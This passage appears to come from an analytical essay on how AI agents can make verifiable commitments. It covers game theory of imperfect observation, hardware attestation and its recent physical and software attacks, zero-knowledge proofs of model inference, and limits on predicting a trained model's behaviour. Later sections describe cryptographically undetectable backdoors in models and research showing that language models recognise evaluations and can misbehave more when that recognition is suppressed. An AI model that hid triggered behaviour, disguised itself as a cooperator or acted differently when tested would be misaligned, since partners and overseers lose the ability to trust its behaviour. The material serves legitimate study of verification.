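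For Bagwell's payoffs, the same calculation gives a cut-off of one half. If Ben sees Ana's choice 60 per cent of the time and otherwise assumes S, she gets 5 by sticking to S and an average of 4.8 by switching to C, so she sticks to S. A check that often returns "don't know" can therefore support a commitment that a 99 per cent accurate check with unnoticed errors would not support in pure strategies. This gives designers a reason to make checks return "don't know" rather than guess.

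### Students and simulated populations

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the theory on 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin, using payoffs with the same structure as Bagwell's. They split the students into three groups of 40, half of them leaders, with signals that were wrong 0, 1 or 10 per cent of the time. Everyone played five rounds for money and never met the same opponent twice. In the two groups with errors, the leader put a note of the choice in an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside.

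| Signal wrong | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 10 per cent noise, most leaders began by playing as Bagwell's result predicts, but they changed their choice with experience. Huck and Müller ran another 10 per cent session with 22 students and ten rounds, in which the number of leaders playing S rose from 3 of 11 in the first round to 9 of 11 in each of the last three.

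This happened because the followers took the signal at face value, and the leaders learned that they could rely on this. Bagwell's pure equilibrium requires followers to ignore the signal and play C, but those who saw a signal of S played C in only 16 of 212 cases. The leaders with a perfect signal did no better over time, apparently because some of them got bored and tried something different. The groups were small, but the trend in both noisy versions is clear. Machines may not behave the same way, because the students were making a mistake by trusting the signal, according to Bagwell's argument, and an agent that reasons more exactly might not make it.

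Schlag and Oechssler (2000) reached a less encouraging result in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, which studied the noisy game under many models of evolution and learning. Almost all of these models allowed the outcome with no first-mover advantage, and often it was the only outcome they selected. One reason may be that when nearly every leader plays S, followers who always play S get slightly higher payoffs than those who read the signal. If followers stop reading it, leaders do better by playing C.

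### When looking has a price

Ben may be able to see Ana's choice perfectly, but only for a fee. Checking a program takes time and computing power, so this is probably the normal case for machines. If Ana's choice is certain in equilibrium, Ben already knows what he would see, so he doesn't pay. Ana then plays C because she knows he isn't looking. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) shows that any fee, however small, eliminates all the value of commitment in pure equilibria.

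Mixed strategies help here again. Suppose the fee for looking is 0.01. In one equilibrium of Bagwell's game, Ana plays S 99 per cent of the time, and Ben looks half the time and otherwise plays S. Looking gains him 1 unit when she has played C, which happens one time in a hundred, so his average gain equals the fee. Ana gets 5 if she plays S. If she plays C, she gets 4 when he looks and 6 when he doesn't, which also averages 5. She therefore keeps all her advantage, even though Ben checks only half the time.

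This solution requires the leader to randomise, and in some games she never will. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) consider rivals who compete for a prize by choosing how much to spend, as lobbyists do. The leader, who spends first, has a single best amount, however likely the rival is to look. She always chooses it, so the rival never pays to look, and her commitment is worthless at any fee above zero.

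The result reverses when the second player observes the outcome of the first player's action instead of the action itself. In a long-jump competition, for example, the second athlete sees how far the first one jumped, not how hard the first one tried. The distance depends partly on luck, so the second athlete always learns something by watching. Morgan and Várdy show that if the second player can pay to see results of this kind, and the fee is low enough, the first player keeps the full advantage. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that in contests where the second player can choose how precise a signal to buy, a mixed equilibrium also fully preserves the value of commitment.

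Morgan and Várdy (2013) found the same fragility in standard models of firms that compete on quantity or price. They also found that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational, which fits what the students did in Berlin.

Ana could avoid the fee problem by paying for the check herself and sending Ben the result. But in Bagwell's game Ben would rather not receive it, because he gets 2 when Ana knows he can see her choice and 4 when she knows he can't. He would willingly commit to not looking. A partner has a reason to make checking easy only if the commitment benefits both sides.

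### Contracts that the owner can replace in secret

In the earlier example of two firms, publicly paying a manager for sales made the rival cut back to 15 units and raised the owner's profit from 400 to 450. Suppose the rival can't see the manager's contract. If it still expected a manager paid for sales and made 15 units, the owner could secretly pay the manager for profit instead. The manager would then make 22.5 units, and the owner would earn about 506 rather than 450. The rival can work this out, so it doesn't cut back. Both firms end up making 20 units and earning 400, as if there were no delegation.

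*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that a contract outsiders can't see cannot change the outcome if everyone knows that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent. These conditions usually fail. The owner may then need particular terms to motivate the agent or share risk with it, and Katz showed that such terms can also commit the agent towards outsiders. For example, if everyone knows that salespeople in an industry won't work without commission, a buyer can infer that the salesperson is keen to close the deal.

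The owner of a software agent seldom has to give it incentives, so a partner has less evidence from which to infer how it will behave. If the owner can replace the program after the partner has inspected it, the partner should expect the owner to use whichever program suits the owner best at that point.

### Catching a program that cheats

In the games so far, the partner decides how to respond after seeing the evidence. In a program equilibrium, each side's response is already written into its program. Ana therefore can't dismiss an alarm on the grounds that Ben was bound to be honest, and a small error in her check need not destroy the equilibrium, as long as the check is accurate enough to make cheating unprofitable.

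In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Ana's program cooperates unless it catches Ben's program planning to defect, which it does with probability d. If Ben cheats, he gets 1 when her program catches his and 5 when it doesn't:

1 × d + 5 × (1 − d) = 5 − 4d

The agent gets 3 by being honest, so the partner's check deters it from cheating only if d, the probability that the check catches cheating, is at least one half. A check that misses almost half of all cheating is therefore accurate enough.

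If successful cheating paid 100 instead of 5, he would expect 100 − 99d from it, and d would have to be at least 97/99, or about 0.98. At 1,000, Ana could afford to miss only about one cheat in 500. In general,

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where T is the payoff from successful cheating, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. Multiplying all three by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so a large deal doesn't need a better check merely because it is large. It needs one if cheating pays far more than the deal itself. A test that is good enough for routine trade between two agents could therefore be useless for an agreement in which one betrayal would give the cheat lasting control over the other side.

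Ana could make up for a weak check with a larger penalty. With a temptation of 100 and a check that catches only half of all cheats, a deposit of 95 that Ben forfeits if caught would deter him. But if the check also raises a false alarm against 5 per cent of honest programs, an honest Ben would lose his deposit one time in twenty. His average payoff would then be −1.9, so he would rather have no deal.

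She could instead run several checks. If each one independently catches half of all cheats, six together catch 98.4 per cent, which would be enough if there were no false alarms. But if each check has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, at least one of the six wrongly accuses an honest Ben about 26 per cent of the time. If his program cooperates while hers defects, he gets nothing in those cases, and his average payoff from honesty is lower than from cheating. A seventh check makes cheating the worse choice again, but his average payoff from honesty is then only about 2.1 instead of 3. The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently, since seven checks that all miss the same cheats are no better than one.

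False alarms also tempt Ana to make the check too strict, because each one lets her program defect against a cooperator. Ben therefore has to examine the check as well as the program. It would be safer if an alarm made both programs withdraw.

### Partial transparency

Some cheats are harder to spot than others, which a single detection probability leaves out. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, in which each possible program has a probability. The belief depends on which program the opponent submitted, but it may not single that program out. It can range from identifying the opponent's program exactly, as in the previous section, to being the same whatever the opponent submits.

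Duclaux and colleagues prove that some kinds of information about a partner's program do not help the players. They say that Ben has undetectable deviations if, whatever program he submits and whatever it learns about Ana's, he could have submitted another that looks identical to her and takes any action he likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

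If Ana's program cooperates with Ben's, Ben can replace his program with one that defects but looks the same to hers. Her program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and Ben gains. Even knowing the size of Ben's program, its author and half of its code wouldn't help Ana if the rest of the code could still make it do anything.

Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. If Ana only sees how Ben's program responds to a set of test cases, he can make it do anything in the others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real negotiation. This is a known difficulty with models that recognise tests.

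To see how much information is enough, they ran experiments with the eight programs from their population simulations, which include DUPOC and CUPOD. Each program cooperated if its belief gave a high enough probability to opponents that it would cooperate with. The researchers called this required probability the program's caution. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removed, from 0 to 1. In one version, the belief tended to confuse programs that behave alike, and in the other, programs with similar code. The lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium was:

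| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A transparency of 0.14 is roughly like narrowing eight equally likely programs down to six, while 0.48 is roughly like narrowing them to three, and 0.66 to two. Programs that required certainty had to identify their opponent exactly.

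The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural beliefs and 80 per cent caution, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

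The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs and on the eight programs. They also depend on the assumption that certain proofs are too long for the programs to find, and whether this is true is an open question in logic. If the programs could find them, high transparency would still lead to full cooperation, but some cautious programs would also cooperate at scattered lower levels of transparency.

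A more serious limitation is that players could choose only among the eight programs. None was a defector built to pass for a cooperator, which is what a cheat in a real negotiation would try to write. Even a belief that removes most of the uncertainty about familiar programs may be little help with a new one designed to look like them.

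## Proving which program is running

Even if Ben has read every line of Ana's agent and approves of it, he can't rely on it unless he knows that her machine is running the code he read, that nobody will replace it before the deal is done, and that no other program or person can act in its place. Engineers have two main ways to give him this evidence. Special chips can report which program they are running, and mathematical proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer.

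### Matching the code to a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. Anyone can compute a file's hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, and trial and error would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. If Ana publishes the hash of her agent, Ben can check whether any file he receives is that agent. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment, but it only fixes the contents of a file, and Ana can still run a different one.

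Ben reads source code, but Ana's machine runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. The same source can produce different machine code when compiled on different computers, so the hashes may not match even if Ana is honest. Ben needs a reproducible build, where everyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. Large cloud companies don't always offer this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses protected hardware, gives two examples. Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected machines, but not the firmware's source code. Microsoft has published the source code of its equivalent, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from that source.

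If the agent is a language model, its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The hash therefore has to cover the weights and any standing instructions as well as the code.

### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's own software. Intel's SGX protects single programs in this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a server. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what is inside. Intel describes it as demonstrating that a program is properly set up on a particular machine. Details vary between products, but the process is roughly this:

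1. Ana loads her agent into the protected area. As it starts, the hardware and its built-in software hash the agent's initial contents. The result is called the measurement.
2. Ben sends a random number. The agent asks the hardware for a report that contains the measurement, the version of the chip's security software, Ben's number and a public key that the agent has just created.
3. The hardware signs the report with a private key that is supposed never to leave the protected area.
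4. A chain of certificates accompanies the signature. A key that belongs to this one chip vouches for the signing key, and the manufacturer vouches for the chip's key.
5. Ben follows the chain back to the manufacturer's public key, which he already has. He checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any certificate, that the security software is up to date, that the random number is his, and that the measurement matches the program he has read.

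If everything matches, Ben can use the agent's public key to send it messages that only it can read, and to recognise its replies.

The measurement describes the program at start-up. If the agent can download new instructions, its behaviour may change while the measurement stays the same, so Ben has to check that the code doesn't allow this. If Ana shuts the agent down and starts another, the new one will have a different measurement and won't have the old agent's private key.

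Attestation also can't show that Ana has only one agent. As with an agent whose code is frozen, the remedy is to give the attested agent sole control of what is at stake. If a smart contract releases Ana's money only when signed with the key that the agent created inside the protected area, her other agents can still negotiate but can't spend that money. Ana can still shut the agent down, so the contract also has to specify what happens to the money if the agent stops responding.

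### Isolation, measurement and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that people often confuse isolation, measurement and physical custody. Isolation stops other software from reading or changing the program. Measurement identifies the program. Custody concerns who can physically reach the machine, and an ordinary attestation from an Intel or AMD chip contains no information about it. According to the post, anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement, and the attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data centre.

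Two attacks in the autumn of 2025, both requiring physical access to the server, showed how much this matters. WireTap, disclosed in September, broke the attestation of Intel SGX on servers with an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers used second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000 to obtain a signing key in under 45 minutes. They could then forge attestations that Intel's own checking software accepted. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that promises confidential contracts, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

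In October, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the result to newer memory and to Intel TDX, again with equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The forged attestations passed at Intel's highest level of trust even when the measurements in them were nonsense. The researchers could also present an attestation from someone else's Nvidia AI chip as their own while running the work without protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

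Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD gave the same reason for planning no countermeasures in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that Intel can't fix existing processors with an update, because the problem lies in how the hardware encrypts memory.

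The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers, but it is much less reassuring in a negotiation. If Ana's agent runs on her own server, she has both the strongest reason to forge the attestation and physical access to the machine. For the price of a laptop, she could show Ben a valid attestation for an agent that she isn't running.

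### What changed in 2026

The attacks became cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes. An attacker who also controls the server's software can then make a backdoored virtual machine on Intel TDX pass attestation as a legitimate one. The device drops some memory updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. This is particularly dangerous for agents that keep accounts. Suppose an agent with a budget of 2,000 euros has spent 1,100. If it reads an old record that shows no spending, it may spend another 2,000, even though its program is exactly the one its partner approved.

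*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that uses only software and needs no physical access. An operator who controls the server can use this attack to read and change a protected machine's memory, or to forge valid attestation reports. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, leaks data from protected machines on AMD processors. Manufacturers can often fix flaws in software or firmware with an update, but an attestation that a partner relied on before the update may have been forged.

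A different problem affects the connection between Ben and the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can redirect a connection after a genuine machine has passed the check. Ben would verify a genuine server and then send his data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected systems in use, including the one Meta built to process WhatsApp messages privately.

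Intel's main answer to the custody problem is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. According to *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), each attestation already contains an identifier for the machine. The owner, a cloud company or another organisation signs the endorsement, which links this identifier to the owner's name. If the identifiers in the attestation and the endorsement match, Ben learns who operates the machine that produced the attestation. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which makes its old endorsements useless. Intel had not released the software for this when the Ritual employee's post appeared, but by July 2026 it had published open-source tools to create and check endorsements.

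An endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it. Bronk and colleagues leave each user to decide which signers to trust, and the format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If Ana rents her server from a cloud company with no stake in the negotiation, the company's signature is useful evidence that she can't tamper with the hardware. If Ana is herself a cloud company, as some large AI developers nearly are, her own signature adds no evidence that she can't.

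Intel is also reducing the number of systems it has to defend. In October 2026 it announced that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. It will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. TEE.fail and DDRop broke TDX too, so who has custody of the machine still matters.

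In practice, networks that depend on this hardware no longer accept machines based on an attestation alone. The Ritual employee found that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. A reader objected that the post explains why nobody should trust this hardware, then recommends trusting three American cloud companies. The author replied that the attacks require physical access to the machine, which guards and locked data centres make difficult, but conceded that governments remain a threat. US authorities issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, and a provider that receives one can be required to hand over a customer's records and keep the request secret.

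Ana and Ben could spread the risk by running the same agent with several operators and accepting a decision only if all the copies agree. Suppose each of three operators has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. A false decision gets through only if all three are corrupt, a chance of about 1 in 8,000. But if every copy holds the same secret, the chance that at least one operator leaks it rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. Adding operators also gives less protection against false decisions if they use the same flawed chip or answer to the same government.

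### Proving an answer instead of a machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Ben then doesn't have to trust Ana's hardware or whoever guards it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement for language models. Ana publishes her model's architecture, A, which specifies its layers and their sizes but not its weights. She also publishes c, a cryptographic commitment to the weights. When Ben sends a prompt x, she returns an answer y and a proof that

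there are weights W such that Com(W) = c and A(W, x) = y

where Com is the function that produces the commitment. Ben runs a short program on A, x, y, c and the proof, and it accepts or rejects. He never sees W.

A short proof can cover billions of operations. Many of these systems rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. The system encodes the calculation so that an error in any step makes two particular polynomials differ, and then compares them at a random point. If there are 10⁷⁶ possible points and the degree is a billion, two different polynomials would pass with a probability of at most one in 10⁶⁷. Cryptography prevents Ana from changing the polynomials after she learns which point the check will use.

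Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. With the zkLLM system, proving an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) takes about 620 seconds, and checking the proof takes about 2.4 seconds. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues give a proving time of under 15 minutes and a proof size of about 200 kilobytes. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need roughly 20 hours for each answer. Protected hardware adds far less delay. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements in which Nvidia's protected mode slowed language models by no more than 7 per cent.

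In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) proves each of a model's layers separately. Hashes link the proofs, so Ben can check that the output of one layer is the input of the next. Several machines can work on the proofs at once. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the proofs total only about 83 kilobytes. Wang estimates from tests on smaller networks that proving GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes if the layers were done in turn, or two minutes on 12 graphics processors. An auditor can save effort by checking only the most sensitive layers, but then loses the full guarantee. Wang intends the method for important decisions and later audits, where a delay of minutes is acceptable, and not for live conversation.

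A much faster method checks only a sample of the calculation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the model's operator commit to every intermediate value in the network. The checker picks a random value in the last layer and confirms that it follows from the values that feed into it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here a_j is the value being checked, the a_i are the values that feed into it, the w_ij are the model's weights and φ is a fixed function. The checker then picks one of the a_i at random and repeats the test, layer by layer, back to the input. Testing random values from across the network worked less well, because a substitute model's early layers often looked normal and discrepancies appeared only near the output.

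This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker. The method is meant to detect a model that behaves very differently from the agreed one. A substitute that behaved differently only on one clause of one contract would fall outside the guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the intermediate values, on an image classifier and on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, and none succeeded. They conjecture that forgery is hard in general but haven't proved it. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values, so it isn't zero-knowledge. It suits repeated dealings in which each check adds to the chance of catching a cheat and the penalty for cheating is large.

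If two operators run the model and at least one is honest, a referee can also check the result with little computation. When their answers differ, the referee asks both for their intermediate results at the halfway point. If these agree, the dispute lies in the second half of the calculation, and otherwise in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until a single step is left, then checks that step directly. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one more round.

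### Which weights the proof is about

A valid proof shows that some weights match the commitment and produce the answer, but not that they are the weights Ben has in mind. Gong and colleagues demonstrate this with a "hollow model". A provider advertises a large model but chooses weights that make most of it redundant, so a much smaller model can give the same answers at a fraction of the cost. The hollow model's weights still match the commitment and produce the answer, so its proofs are valid and look no different from those of a genuine model. Gong and colleagues note that two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, describe such proofs as if they confirmed a model's size.

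The attack applies only when the weights are secret. If Ana uses a public model, Ben can compute the commitment himself from the published weights and compare it with hers.

In a negotiation, which model Ana runs matters more than how large it is. She could publish excellent test results for a cooperative model, then commit to the weights of a ruthless one with the same architecture. To rule this out, Ben could ask a mutually trusted auditor to inspect and test the weights and publish the commitment to them. He could also run his own tests and demand proof that each answer came from the committed weights. Because the commitment stays the same between the tests and the negotiation, he would know that he is negotiating with the model he tested. How well the tests predict its later behaviour is a separate problem.

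The rest of the calculation needs the same care. If Ana keeps part of the prompt secret, it could contain an instruction to break the deal and the proof would still be valid. If the model's answers are partly random, she could ask it the same question a hundred times and send only the answer she likes best, unless both sides fix the source of randomness beforehand. She could also write the reply herself, so Ben has to reject any message without a proof, just as a contract tied to an attested agent has to reject any signature but that agent's.

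### The cryptography underneath

All these methods assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve. If Ana could find two files with the same hash, she could show Ben one and run the other. If she could forge the chipmaker's signature, she could make up a chip and have it attest to anything, without touching a server. Wang notes that NanoZK is not secure against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, because it relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which such a computer could solve.

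Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust a scheme mainly because capable people have tried to break it and failed, and AI is changing how much assurance that record gives. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that one researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Human experts had missed the flaw in two years of review. Finding the attack took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of the keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, this would reduce the work of breaking it from 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible, to 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker could manage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it, so the review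 process worked as intended.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. They now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies had also restricted access to the findings.

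Attestation will also have to move to post-quantum cryptography. The July draft for Intel's ownership endorsements specifies ES384, an elliptic-curve signature that is not one of the post-quantum standards. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to TDX.

The longer a commitment has to last, the more it matters whether its cryptography stays secure. If Ana and Ben check an attestation, exchange goods and finish within an hour, a signature scheme that fails next year can't undo the deal. If Ana locks up assets for 30 years, the cryptography has to stay secure for all that time, and if nobody can change the lock, nobody can upgrade its cryptography. The parties could let a trusted group replace the cryptography when necessary, but then that group could undo the commitment.

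### Inspecting a secret and forgetting it

Protected hardware also lets a machine agent promise to forget something, a promise that people can't reliably keep. This would help with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once the buyer has seen it, they no longer need to pay.

Suppose Ana has a good invention, worth 60 to her if she keeps it secret and 100 to Ben. Half of the inventions people offer Ben are worthless, and he can't tell which without seeing the details, so he would pay at most 50 for one he hasn't inspected. Ana and anyone else with a good invention would refuse that price, which leaves only worthless inventions on offer, so Ben buys nothing. If Ana shows him the details first, he can use them for free. They therefore don't trade, although any price between 60 and 100 would benefit both.

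Schlegel and Sun propose that the buyer commit to forgetting. Ben sends an agent into a trusted execution environment, and Ana uses attestation to check that its program will delete everything unless the two sides agree. She then encrypts the details so that only this program can read them. If the agent finds the invention good, Ben pays, say, 80 and receives the details, which leaves each of them 20 better off. If not, the agent erases what it has seen, and Ben learns only that there was no deal. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement, by contrast, leaves the buyer knowing the secret and relies on monitoring and lawsuits. Schlegel and Sun relate their proposal to earlier work on "NDAI agreements", non-disclosure agreements designed for AI agents, where they note that preventing leaks is still a challenge.

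In game theory, a player who can't tell two situations apart has to act the same way in both. Standard models assume perfect recall, meaning players never lose a distinction they could once make. Schlegel and Sun add a move that erases chosen distinctions. The player remembers making the move, and the others can see it, but the player can't recover the erased distinctions. After a failed negotiation, Ben knows that the deal failed but is otherwise in the same position as if he had never seen the invention.

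The agent's reports need strict limits. If it could announce any price, Ben could program it to hide part of the secret in the digits of an offer that Ana was sure to reject. A safer design fixes the price beforehand and lets the agent report only yes or no.

An auctioneer could use the same device to prove that it has forgotten the losing bids and so can't exploit them in a later sale. An agent that forgets earlier offers can't build a reputation for stubbornness, which removes one of the causes of delay in Abreu and Gul's model of bargaining. But a seller who would otherwise be tempted to cut prices for the remaining customers might use forgetting to keep prices high, at the buyers' expense.

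A leak is more harmful here than in most uses of attestation, because nobody can make Ben forget what has left the box. Suppose Ben may be able to read the protected memory, and that if he can, he uses the invention without paying and Ana gets nothing. At a price of 80, she gains from taking part only if the chance of this is below 25 per cent. If the invention were worth 79 to her instead of 60, the chance would have to be below 1.25 per cent. She should certainly not let Ben keep the box in his own building, where he might be able to compromise it with $159 of parts and a few minutes alone with the server.

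## Predicting what a trained model will do

Suppose Ben has the weights of Ana's agent and proof that every message he receives comes from them. He still can't tell whether the agent will keep a promise, because its policy is encoded in billions of numbers instead of written rules. Training adjusted those numbers until the outputs were good enough. Many different sets of weights also produce the same policy. For example, swapping two neurons in one layer, along with their connections, changes the file without changing the outputs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this a "representational bottleneck". Feeding one network's weights into another would take far too much computing power, and it is unclear what the second network could learn from them.

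### Why no general check exists

Part of Ben's problem would remain even if Ana's agent were an ordinary program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose Ben had a checker that could always determine whether a program will ever defect. He could take any program that never defects and add an instruction to defect once it stops. The new program defects exactly when the original eventually stops, so Ben could use the checker to find out whether the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

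The theorem rules out only a method that is always right about every program. A checker can still be right about many programs and return "don't know" for the rest, and people can prove things about particular short programs, such as FairBot. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that reads a limited amount of text and gives a limited answer, because Ben could in principle try every input. But if the network recognises 50,000 word fragments and reads 1,000 at a time, he would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs to try.

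Verification software reasons about whole ranges of inputs at once. Guy Katz and colleagues introduced an influential method in *Reluplex* (2017) and tested it on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They could check, for example, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a set range of distances and speeds. Each network had only 300 units, but each unit could be on or off, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their method can skip most of these, but they proved that the problem is NP-complete, so the time any known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

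Later tools can check networks with millions of weights, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether a small change to a picture can change the label the network gives it. To use such a tool on a negotiator, Ben would first have to express "bargains in good faith" as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Behaviour planted on purpose

Ana may also have hidden something in the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test will find, given standard assumptions in cryptography. In their most general method, the model checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature. If so, it does what the planter wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Ben would have to forge a signature to trigger the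 hidden behaviour, so he could test the model for years without seeing it. Ana has the key, so she can trigger it by putting a signature in an ordinary-looking message.

Someone who examined the model's structure might notice a part that checks signatures. But for certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues could hide the backdoor in the random numbers used to set it up. Even someone with all the weights and the training data then can't efficiently tell the model from a clean one. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built a cryptographically locked backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Having the weights doesn't help anyone trigger the backdoor.

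Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a model is meant to compute a linear function f. To find f(x), Ben can choose a random r, ask for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither question is likely to contain the trigger. This method relies on f being linear, and a negotiating policy doesn't have such a convenient structure.

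Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on undetectable deviations implies that if both sides could plant behaviour like this, they would gain nothing by inspecting each other's weights. Ana and Ben could avoid the danger by using a public model that neither of them trained, which would leave only the risk of accidental behaviour.

### Trial negotiations

Ben's most direct option is to test the agent in simulated negotiations. If it keeps its word in all of 1,000 simulations, drawn at random from the situations it will face, he can be 95 per cent confident that it would break its word in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such situations. He learns nothing about the kinds of situation he left out. He also has to assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in a real negotiation.

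Language models can often tell whether they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

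Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of an early version. But because the model so often wrote that it was in a test, Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work.

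Ben could make his tests more realistic by replaying past negotiations up to the moment of decision, or by mixing tests with small real deals. These methods work best for routine trade, because past negotiations and small deals are a poor guide to what the agent would do when far more is at stake.

### Reading the model and its history

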